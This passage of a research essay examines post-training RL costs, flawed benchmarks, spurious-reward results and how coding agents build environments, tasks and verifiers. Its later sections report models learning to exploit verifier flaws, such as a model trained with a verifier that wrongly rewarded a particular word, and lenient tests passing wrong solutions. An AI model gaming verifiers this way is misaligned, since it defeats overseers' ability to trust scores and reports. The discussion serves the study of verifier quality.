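All three projects in the table started from a model that another company had pretrained. Making the base model took most of Olmo 3's training time, so a team that starts from a public base model avoids most of that training.

The projects started from finished base models, so their budgets are misleading estimates of what it costs to build a model like theirs from scratch. This matters less for premise 3, because a laboratory's post-training researchers also start from a finished base model.

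Distillation is a more serious problem, because a small team can learn from a model stronger than its own, while a frontier laboratory usually can't. DeepScaleR, an RL project on a model with 1.5 billion weights, started from a Qwen math model that had already been fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested all three models on AIME 2025. The original Qwen model scored 5.7%, the distilled version 22.3%, and DeepScaleR 30.3%, so distillation added about twice as many points as RL did.

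About two thirds of the total gain therefore came before DeepScaleR's own training began. The split is almost the same on AIME 2024. This split may somewhat exaggerate the effect of distillation, because the original model could write only about 4,000 tokens per answer, while the other two could write about 32,000. Even so, a budget for DeepScaleR that omits the distilled starting model leaves out most of what made the result possible.

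### Gains that shrink on re-testing

Some of the gains that open projects reported may not be real. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few lucky answers can look like a large gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on small math benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points.

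They then re-tested published models under the same conditions and averaged ten runs on each AIME test. The table shows scores before and after each project's own training.

| Project | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Light-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | RL | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 |
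| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | imitation of R1 | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | imitation of R1 | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but these disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested it. Among the RL projects that started from the smaller distilled model, they found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. Training models to imitate stronger ones produced more reliable gains, which also held up better on the newer problems.

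RL projects that started from base models improved on them, but some gains appeared only on older tests. LIMR raised a Qwen math model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero is the best evidence that RL can help without distillation in the same project. It scored much higher than its base model on both tests and beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks.

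Re-testing weakens the original papers' case for premise 3 but doesn't refute the premise. Small teams did get real gains from RL, but much less often than their papers suggest. A laboratory that relied on a single test that used little compute would adopt many methods that don't work.

### Scores that rise with random rewards

Even a real gain doesn't prove that the tasks or verifiers were good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen math model on the same problems several times, changing only how they scored its answers. The table shows how much the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 49.4% in each run.

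| What earned the reward | Rise in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards nearly always failed with models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, which improved little or got worse. They also mostly failed on AIME 2025, whose problems were too new to be in the models' pretraining data. Training with flawed rewards changed the Qwen model's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers clearly worked better.

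Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with every kind of reward raised the share of answers that used code to around 90% or more. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this increase to the cap that the training algorithm puts on each update. The cap affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so even random rewards can strengthen behavior that the model already favors.

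Other researchers suspect that the model had been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a study in which the same Qwen model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with flawed rewards leads the model to retrieve such memorized answers instead of working them out. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third explanation, that strong models of any family can benefit, and considers the question open.

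Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen math models are very sensitive to prompt format. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the untrained model on MATH-500 under their own conditions, about 15 points above Shao and colleagues' figure. Compared with that baseline, Shao and colleagues' final scores would be gains of only 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct rewards. These are rough estimates, because the trained models might also score differently under Hochlehnert and colleagues' conditions. *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, a LessWrong post, found the same kind of problem in most of the seven popular RL papers it covered, which include *Spurious Rewards*.

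These results suggest caution when using small models to test environments. Suppose a team builds a new set of math tasks, trains a Qwen model on them, and sees its score rise by 20 points. Before crediting the tasks, the team needs to repeat the run with random rewards, try another model family, and use problems written after the model's pretraining. These checks take more compute, but without them the experiment is less informative than it looks.

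*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random-reward training to measure how much further training can improve a model's performance without any information about which answers are correct. Any additional gain from real rewards would then be a better estimate of what the verifier adds.

### Shorter tasks and longer ones

The open projects did best on short problems. On longer tasks, small differences in reliability add up.

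SERA-32B fell further behind Devstral-Small-2 when attempts could be longer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SERA scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Devstral scored 50.0%. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 54.2% and 59.1%. Devstral reached 68.0% with a limit of 256,000, well above SERA's best reported score. Shen and colleagues had trained SERA on at most 32,000 tokens at a time, because longer text needs more memory and slows experiments. This limit kept training costs down but probably also made SERA weaker on longer tasks.

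The comparison with closed frontier models is less direct. Shen and colleagues write that closed agents are more powerful. SERA-32B roughly matched GLM-4.5-Air, one of its teachers, at the 32,000-token limit, and they consider GLM-4.5-Air about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By that comparison, a small team had roughly matched a model that Anthropic had released 11 months earlier.

Shen and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified for all their evaluations, and it tests fairly short tasks. Attempts at them are about a fifth as long as attempts at frontier tasks in 2025. The main results for INTELLECT-3 cover mathematics, short programming problems, and questions on science and general knowledge, even though its training included software repair and web research. Senghaas and colleagues say their next step is further training on agent tasks.

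There is good evidence that small teams can approach the performance of recent frontier models on short, checkable problems, but little evidence that they can do so on long agent tasks. Laboratories now want environments for these long tasks, which also use the most compute per attempt.

### Who builds the shared environments

Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public website where people publish environments that others can use for training or testing. Each environment is a separate software package with its own version number, so contributors don't need to learn a whole training system's code. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Will Brown compares the hub to GitHub and says the company wants people to have reasons to show off their work there.

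More than 500 environments appeared within a few months, on subjects from theorem proving to tax, so people outside the big laboratories are clearly willing and able to build them. They weren't necessarily all volunteers, though, because Prime Intellect encourages the work through a bounty program and a residency.

The number also doesn't measure how useful the environments are. INTELLECT-3 used only a small part of what was available, and its developers had built or adapted the environments they describe in most detail themselves. Outsiders contributed mainly through the public collections of problems used in those environments. Many of these collections came from companies and university groups, which pay their staff.

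Another limitation of shared environments for a frontier laboratory is that anyone can train on them, while laboratories pay extra for exclusive tasks. Public tasks may also be too easy for the strongest models. Shared environments can save a laboratory work on containers, tools and standard verifiers, but it would still need new tasks of the right difficulty.

### Copying a method and finding one

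The replications show that once a method is public, a small team can often repeat it with little compute. The team already knows that the method works, and it can skip the failed attempts that came before the published recipe. It can also download a base model and often train it to imitate a stronger one.

SERA's $2,000 cost covers generating the data and training once, which took 40 GPU-days, or a little over a day on the team's 32 GPUs. It doesn't include the earlier failures that Dettmers (2026) describes in *Building open coding agent SERA*.

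SERA's figures imply $50 per GPU-day, so running all 32 GPUs for a month would cost $48,000. Three people working full time for that month would cost about the same at the $100 an hour that Ryan Greenblatt assumes for a software engineer. If developing SERA took only one month with that staff and GPU use, it cost roughly $96,000, or 48 times as much as the final run.

For INTELLECT-3, the compute would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and two months of full-time work by all 22 authors would cost about $700,000. People's work is therefore about a third of the cost of INTELLECT-3 and half the cost of the other project, both much larger shares than the one-twelfth suggested by Anthropic's planned spending on environments. But these shares depend heavily on how long people worked, and the software behind INTELLECT-3 may have taken much longer than two months to write.

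Finding a new method can take far more compute than using it. Someone who uses Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. Senghaas and colleagues found that slight differences between the programs that generate attempts and those that update the weights could make a run crash after several days. They published a fix, so others can avoid losing those days.

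Discovery doesn't always take much compute. Shen and colleagues found a new, cheaper method with 32 GPUs, because their lack of compute led them to remove parts of existing methods to see which mattered. That took careful thinking and many small experiments, which is how post-training research can work under premise 3. But they used a teacher model, and they tested their ideas on models well behind the frontier.

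Replication may be a better comparison for the argument about coding agents than it first appears, because a laboratory that builds another environment usually applies an RL method it already has to new tasks. It doesn't have to rediscover the method, so its costs should be closer to those of a replication than to those of the original research. The main difference is that the laboratory's tasks have to be hard enough for its strongest model to learn something from them, and tests on small models may not show whether they are.

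## Which steps of building environments coding agents speed up

A laboratory that already has a working RL method still has to build new environments and tasks for it. Premise 4 is that much of this work is coding, which coding agents speed up. The coding falls into five steps:

1. installing software in a container so that it runs
2. building simulators and copies of applications
3. producing tasks
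4. writing first versions of verifiers
5. maintaining evaluation harnesses and data pipelines

Researchers have automated large parts of the first four steps. They usually report what the automated work cost and whether it succeeded, but they don't time people doing the same job with and without agents. Any speedup therefore has to be calculated from an estimate of how long people would have taken.

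### Installing software

A coding environment needs a project's code, compatible versions of the packages it depends on, and a command that runs its tests. People used to work out the versions and the test command by reading the documentation, trying an installation and fixing the errors. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier datasets often took hundreds of hours of human labor and contained at most a few thousand tasks.

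An agent had up to 100 steps to install each project and run its tests. A person then spent about seven minutes per project extracting the right commands from the agent's log, and another minute writing code to read the test results. For 128 projects, that is about 17 hours of human work. The agent's runs cost $160 in total, or $1.25 per project.

Part of the saving came from a better design, which would have saved time even without agents. Tasks in older datasets came from different points in a project's history, so each could need different package versions. Yang and colleagues installed one recent version of each project and created all its tasks there, which avoided what they call the most costly step of the older method.

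Installation fails more often without human help. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write installation instructions and revise them after errors. This worked for at least one task in 31% of projects. An interactive agent sometimes did better but needed far more computing. They used Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, so current models would probably succeed more often.

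Agents have less trouble with software they write themselves. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes AgentWorldModel, a system that generates small database-backed applications, and reports that more than 85% of them built on the first try. A low success rate with existing software does little harm when a laboratory can choose among tens of thousands of public projects, but it matters much more when the laboratory needs one particular program.

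### Rewriting simulators

*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) gives the most precise cost figures. Engineers have spent months rewriting a single simulator so that it doesn't slow down training. Karten and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rewrite four games and a simulated running robot. Four of the new versions use JAX, a library that compiles Python code for GPUs, and the fifth uses Rust, a fast programming language for ordinary processors.

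| Environment | Rewritten from | Agent cost | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battles | about 100,000 lines of TypeScript | $6 | 22,320x in training |
| Pong | optimized C code | $0.05 | 42x in training |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | MuJoCo, a physics simulator | $3.26 | 37x in simulation |
| Pokémon card game | a Python version based on online rules | $4.98 | 6.6x in training |
| Game Boy emulator | C and Python | $0.43 | 1.5x in training |

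An environment that differs slightly from the original can teach a model the wrong behavior, so the researchers checked each copy in four stages:

1. Property tests compare the outputs of single components in the two versions.
2. Interaction tests check sequences that involve several components, such as whether events happen in the right order.
3. Rollout comparisons run 100 complete episodes in both versions, with the same random seeds and actions, and compare every step.
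4. Policy transfer takes a player trained in one version and tests it in the other.

When a check failed, the agent repaired the code and ran the checks again. In the Pokémon battle simulator, the first stage caught 68% of the bugs, the second 24% and the third 8%. The early stages mattered most for complicated code, because a mismatch in a whole episode doesn't show which component caused it. With only rollout comparisons, the agent worked on the robot for 42 rounds without success. With the full set of checks, it needed five. For Pong, the full set only reduced the number of rounds from 15 to 13.

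The 22,320x speedup is an extreme case. The original Pokémon program is a server for people who play online, and in training it ran at only 681 steps per second. A billion steps at that rate would take 17 days. The new version, which runs tens of thousands of battles at once on a GPU, would take about a minute. But where engineers had already optimized a simulator for GPUs, the agent's version was only about as fast. Its robot simulation ran 37 times as fast as the standard single-process version and 1.04 times as fast as MJX, Google's optimized one.

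The $6 cost for Pokémon battles is extrapolated from five of about 30 modules. None of the cost figures includes the work of the people who wrote the prompts, divided the programs into modules and designed the test structure. People also had to step in if the agent made no progress after 50 rounds.

One of the equivalence results is doubtful. Players trained in the new robot simulator scored 1,026 there on average and 1,133 in the original. This 107-point gap exceeds the 100-point margin that Karten and colleagues set for calling the two versions equivalent, yet they report that the new simulator passed.

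These are game and physics simulators, not office or coding environments. Most had an existing program that the agent could read and run for comparison, but a laboratory that wants a copy of Slack usually can't get Slack's code. The card game is the closest parallel to that situation, since the researchers built the first version from published rules. An early attempt used rules from a different card game, but the tests and a check of the rules revealed the mistake.

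### Building copies of applications

Sellers charged $20,000 or more for a copy of a website or office application. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project from July 2026, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues had agents build ten such applications, including ones for email, banking, team chat, code hosting and holiday rentals.

People write a few example scenarios, which agents expand into a specification and a list of claims that a program can check, for example that certain pages exist and that certain actions change the database. One group of agents then writes the database, the server code and the interface. A second group uses the running application to test the claims, a third groups failures that seem to share a cause, and a fourth makes repairs. An application moves to the next phase when at least 95% of its claims pass and no serious fault remains.

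Agents then write tasks about entries that exist in the database, such as a particular booking. Another agent checks that a user can complete each task through the interface, and the process repeats until at least 95% of the remaining tasks pass every check. To grade an attempt, the system compares the database before and after it. A language model decides whether the change matches the expected one, without seeing the agent's account of what it did.

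Pandya and colleagues also generated two collections of small interfaces for practicing date pickers and search filters. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.4's successful attempts in all 12 environments. The model's average success rate rose from 36.5% to 67.1% on held-out tasks from these environments and new versions of the controls. Running RL on five of the applications raised a separate held-out score from 58.8% to 68.0%.

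Gains on real websites were smaller. The model trained on GPT-5.4's attempts improved from 66.5% to 71.5% on one public benchmark and from 40.5% to 43.4% on another. These tests used a browser service that avoids most blocking of automated visitors. The benchmarks may understate what the model learned, because they mostly involve finding information on public pages, while the copied applications involve logging in and changing records.

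A copy of a website that only looks right may be useless for training. On tasks from the recipe site Allrecipes, a model's score fell from 80% to 75% after training in a shallow copy and rose to 85% after training in a detailed one. On the AI site Hugging Face, the shallow copy made no difference, while the detailed one raised the score from 48% to 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the Allrecipes differences could be due to chance.

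Another experiment supports the idea that building environments faster would help. When Pandya and colleagues increased the number of training attempts in the same environments from 6,400 to 20,000, scores on real websites stopped improving overall, but adding more environments kept raising the score on one of the two benchmarks.

*Echoverse* therefore shows that agents can build usable applications, but not how much labor they save. People supervised the process and checked its output, but the main text doesn't give their hours or the cost of the agents, so we can't compare the method's total cost with a $20,000 purchase.

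### Producing tasks by the thousand

People used to write tasks by hand or pick suitable changes from a project's history. Automatic pipelines generate far more candidate tasks than they need and discard the failures. The table compares four of these pipelines.

| Pipeline | Tasks or environments kept | Share discarded | Agent cost per task | Result on an outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 tasks | 50% of candidate bugs | about 5 cents | 6.8% → 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
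| SWE-rebench | 21,336 tasks | 86% of filtered candidates | – | – |
| Endless Terminals | 3,255 tasks | about half at the last filter | probably under $3.20 for the last filter | 1.1% → 6.7% on TerminalBench 2.0 |
| Echoverse | 12 environments | – | – | 66.5% → 71.5% on WebVoyager |

SWE-smith adds bugs to a working project. A language model rewrites a function badly or undoes an earlier improvement, or a simple program alters the code, for example by changing an operator. SWE-smith can also combine several bugs. It keeps a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. A language model can then write a bug report to use as the prompt.

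Creating the bugs and installing the projects cost about 2.3 cents per task, and a bug report added 2.5 cents. The whole project took one author about 20 hours. At $100 an hour, that adds four cents per task, for a total of about nine cents per task.

Some of the cheapest tasks were nearly as useful for training as more expensive ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on equal numbers of successful attempts at different kinds of task. It solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on bugs from the simple program, which cost almost nothing, and 9.2% after training on undone improvements, which cost the most. It solved 7.7% when the bug reports used in training were written by a model, and 7.8% when they were the original human reports. These differences are well within the margins of error. But it solved only 5.7% after training on bugs that a model had simply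 been asked to introduce.

The rise to 40.2% in the table came from training a larger model to imitate 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers excluded the benchmark's projects from the training data, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar code. But this result doesn't test RL, and much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model, as it did for SERA. Comparing SWE-smith with two earlier datasets, using 500 successful attempts from each, is a fairer measure of the tasks themselves. SWE-smith beat one by about eight points and roughly matched the other.

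SWE-rebench collects real changes instead. Of the 153,400 candidates left after its first filters, only 14% install and pass the later checks. Badertdinov and colleagues list a pipeline, a dataset and a leaderboard as their contributions, but no trained model, so their work is better evidence that tasks can be collected at scale than that they are useful for training. *SWE-Next* (2026) kept an even smaller share, 2,308 of 102,582 candidates, but processed all the candidates in 30 hours by reusing one installation for changes made around the same time.

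In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated tasks from scratch for an agent that types commands into a terminal. A model writes a request, such as analyzing a log file, along with hidden information about the correct result. The model then builds a container and has up to three rounds to repair it. OpenAI's o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline discards the tasks o3 never solves, roughly half of them. At 10 cents per attempt, the low end of Ryan Greenblatt's range, this filter would cost $3.20 per task kept. Most solutions are short, so the true cost was probably lower.

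RL on these tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.6% to 59.0% on held-out tasks from the same pipeline. On the 89 human-written tasks in TerminalBench 2.0, its score rose from 1.1% to 6.7%, or about five more tasks solved. Another model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on the generated tasks but solved only about one more task on TerminalBench. High scores on generated tasks are thus weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

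Many of the tasks are also too easy to train a frontier model. O3 succeeded on all 16 attempts at about half of the remaining tasks. *SETA* (2026), a later project with over 4,500 terminal environments, tries to address this by creating new environments from existing ones while controlling their difficulty.

Prices suggest that these pipelines don't yet replace the tasks laboratories buy. Nine months after SWE-smith showed how to make tasks for a few cents, most purchased tasks still cost $200 to $2,000. One likely reason is that the purchased tasks are harder, since the typical SWE-smith bug involves changing five lines of code.

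### Writing first versions of verifiers

Coding pipelines such as SWE-rebench depend on tests that the original programmers wrote, so they discard useful changes that came without them. Agents can now write the missing tests. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with six million pull requests and uses language models to select one million. Separate agents then build the environment, write tests and write the task description. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also used a language model to write tests for tasks from thousands of projects.

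Outside coding, the agent that creates a task often has information that makes checking easier. In *Endless Terminals*, a model writes tests from a hidden description of the correct result, and the pipeline confirms that the tests fail before anyone attempts the task. In *Echoverse*, agents get the expected answer by querying the application's database.

This is good evidence that agents can write runnable verifiers for thousands of tasks, but weaker evidence that the verifiers are right. A test that fails before the task is done and passes after one known solution is applied may still reject other correct solutions or reward cheating.

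Automatic reviewers don't reliably find such faults either. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people would judge a task's tests to be correct. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. When the model judged whether a task's description was clear enough, it was right 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer.

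### Keeping harnesses and pipelines running

Environments need maintenance because packages change, hardware fails, and new tasks expose old bugs. Engineers normally read logs and try one fix after another, and coding agents can also do this work. The published evidence consists mostly of individual successes.

Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time on the live system and found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes. The company says this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. That would be roughly a tenfold speedup, but it is one case that the company chose to publish.

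The *Echoverse* agents also repaired environments already in use. In the holiday rental application, a faulty control for the number of guests had made many bookings impossible, and fixing it raised the share of bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks the system could grade from 34% to 99%. One fault can make many tasks unusable, so a quick repair can be worth more than adding a few new tasks.

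Karten and colleagues estimate that updating a translated simulator after the original changes costs less than $1, because the existing tests can check the new version. None of these cases shows how often agents fail at maintenance or how much time people spend checking the agents' repairs. There is even less evidence on evaluation harnesses.

### Code that saves compute

Better code can also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Karten and colleagues say that simulation takes 50 to 90% of the time in typical RL training, so making it instantaneous would make training two to ten times as fast. In their faster environments, simulation took at most 4% of training time for networks with 200 million weights.

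Those networks are tiny compared with language models, which use most of their RL compute to generate text, so faster environments would save a smaller share of the total. But there is still waste to remove. INTELLECT-3 reports more than halving the time per training step.

Anthropic measures this kind of optimization more directly. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude can rewrite the code, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

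The 52x figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so, as Anthropic warns, it doesn't mean that the company can train its main models 52 times as fast. The robot simulator shows what to expect when the code is already good, since the agent only matched Google's engineers. A laboratory's main training code has probably had years of similar attention. Agents may save more compute on code for new experiments or environments, which hasn't had that attention.

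If better code let a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the effect would be the same as doubling its research compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, research would go 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Coding agents could therefore speed up post-training research even if compute limits it more than labor does. But a laboratory can't keep doubling the efficiency of the same program, so continued gains would depend on finding new inefficiencies.

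### Strength of the evidence

In the table, "strong" means researchers measured the cost or time and tested the result. "Moderate" means they showed agents can do the work but left out much of the human labor or didn't test the result well. "Weak" means the evidence is mainly individual cases.

| Step | Best evidence | Evidence for a speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Installing popular open-source projects | $1.25 and eight minutes of human work per project | strong |
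| Rewriting simulators that have a version to compare with | under $10 in agent costs, with four stages of checks | strong |
| Building copies of applications | ten working applications, human hours unknown | moderate |
| Producing short coding and terminal tasks | more than 50,000 tasks at about five cents each | strong |
| Producing tasks hard enough for frontier models | purchased tasks still cost $200 to $2,000 | weak |
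| Writing first versions of verifiers | tests for thousands of tasks, correctness uncertain | moderate |
| Maintaining harnesses and data pipelines | one repair in two hours instead of two to three days | weak |

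## Why verifiers and quality control take people's time

Coding agents can write verifiers that run, but those verifiers can still give the wrong score. Within premise 4, the evidence for a speedup is weakest for finding out whether they do. If people have to check every task, generating thousands of them for a few cents each saves a laboratory much less work than one would expect from the price.

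### Passing wrong work and failing right work

A **false positive** is a wrong attempt that passes, and a **false negative** is a correct attempt that fails. For example, a task might be to add a date format to a library. If the tests only use the dates quoted in the prompt, an attempt that handles only those dates will pass. If the tests call a helper function by a name that the original programmer chose and the prompt never mentions, most correct attempts will fail.

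Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at this task and eight are correct. The table shows the number of attempts of each kind and the advantage GRPO assigns to each kind. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

| Verifier | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 8 at +2.65 | – | – | 56 at −0.38 |
| Fails six correct attempts | 2 at +5.57 | 6 at −0.18 | – | 56 at −0.18 |
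| Passes eight wrong attempts | 8 at +1.73 | – | 8 at +1.73 | 48 at −0.58 |

The false negatives cause training to discourage six correct solutions and strongly reinforce two that happened to use the right name. If all eight failed, the model would learn nothing from the task. The false positives cause training to reinforce wrong attempts as much as correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two errors in one number:

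J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that pass, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that fail. J is 1 for the first verifier in the table, 0.25 for the second and 0.86 for the third. The average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so the gaps are 3.0, 1.4 and 2.0. In this model, learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores.

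The formula assumes that errors are random, but a model can learn to trigger a consistent flaw. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, concludes that whether a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors matters more than how often the verifier errs. In one arithmetic experiment it describes, a model trained with a verifier that wrongly rewarded a particular word got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. A low error rate on a sample of attempts is therefore not enough to show that a verifier is safe to train on.

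### Defects that expert review missed

Even task sets that experts have checked closely contain many defects.

| Task set | Checks before release | Later review | Share with defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | three experts on each of 1,699 candidates | at least six engineers on each of 138 tasks | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | people added requirements to the prompts | agents, and five engineers on each of 286 tasks | about 30% of 731 |
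| FrontierMath | expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems | AI-assisted review, then people | 42% of 350 |

SWE-bench Verified itself came from a cleanup in which experts selected 500 tasks from a larger benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 of those tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one prompt asks for a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the prompt never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the prompt didn't ask for.

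The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed. Flawed tasks are probably more common in that group, because a test that rejects correct work makes models fail. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, even though the original selection took about 5,100 individual expert reviews.

Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected about one in five of the previously passing solutions from the 30 leading agents, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

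OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. Neither count covers the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, which may also include broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That range does not include tasks whose tests are too lenient.

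FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of the corrected errors may have been minor, but the first estimate was far too low.

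Developers built all three sets to test models, not to train them. Tasks built for training could be better or worse, and most of them are private.

### Hard tasks and broken tasks look alike

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two leading models audit SWE-Gym, a public training set of coding tasks from GitHub. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative solution that a model had written and considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. Among the tasks that survived the audit, 26% of the distinct solutions that passed the tests were wrong, and the models didn't agree that another 37% were right.

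The faulty tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct work in 74% of the tasks that the starting model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a missing sentence to the prompt raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

This is awkward for laboratories because they want tasks near the limit of what a model can do. *RL Environments are Worthless*, by Chakra Labs, a company that sells tasks, says that laboratories expect a model to solve a task within five attempts less than 30% of the time. If every attempt has the same chance, the pass rate is below about 7%. Faulty tests also produce low pass rates, so the pass rate can't show whether a task is hard or broken. Having another expert solve the task without seeing the answer can settle it, but that takes as long as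 the task does.

To measure the value of checking, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with nine billion weights separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, scores were 2.4 points higher with the audited tasks on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on another. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. Those tasks had almost no effect on the weights, while flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied a fifth of the groups it learned from.

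Stricter tests that caught a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference. This suggests that tests that reject correct work deserve attention first. But the runs lasted only 80 steps, and a longer run would give a model more time to find and exploit lenient tests.

### What task builders find difficult

The people Barber and Denain interviewed described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said that making a task resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of changes. Setting the difficulty means planning a whole collection of tasks, including some the model doesn't yet solve, some it solves 5% of the time and some it solves 30% of the time. The tasks also need to draw on related skills, so that learning one helps with the next.

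Another founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a younger AI company said it is difficult both to find people who can oversee the work and to make sure contractors don't just hand it to a language model. Better models can add to the checking because they make it easier to submit a plausible task that nobody has thought through.

The same thing happens with environments. One researcher complained that people use AI to quickly code buggy copies of websites, and that this has produced many useless environments. This is consistent with the *Echoverse* experiments, in which training in shallow copies of two websites didn't improve a model's scores on the real ones.

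These are anonymous opinions, and none of the interviewees said how many hours checking takes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. At the $100 an hour that Ryan Greenblatt assumes, that is $84 per task. Generating a SWE-smith task costs about nine cents, including labor, so repairing or retiring a SWE-bench Pro task costs roughly 900 times as much.

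The repair also left some flaws behind. When Rajan had a model look for wrong solutions that would still pass, it found them for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired set.

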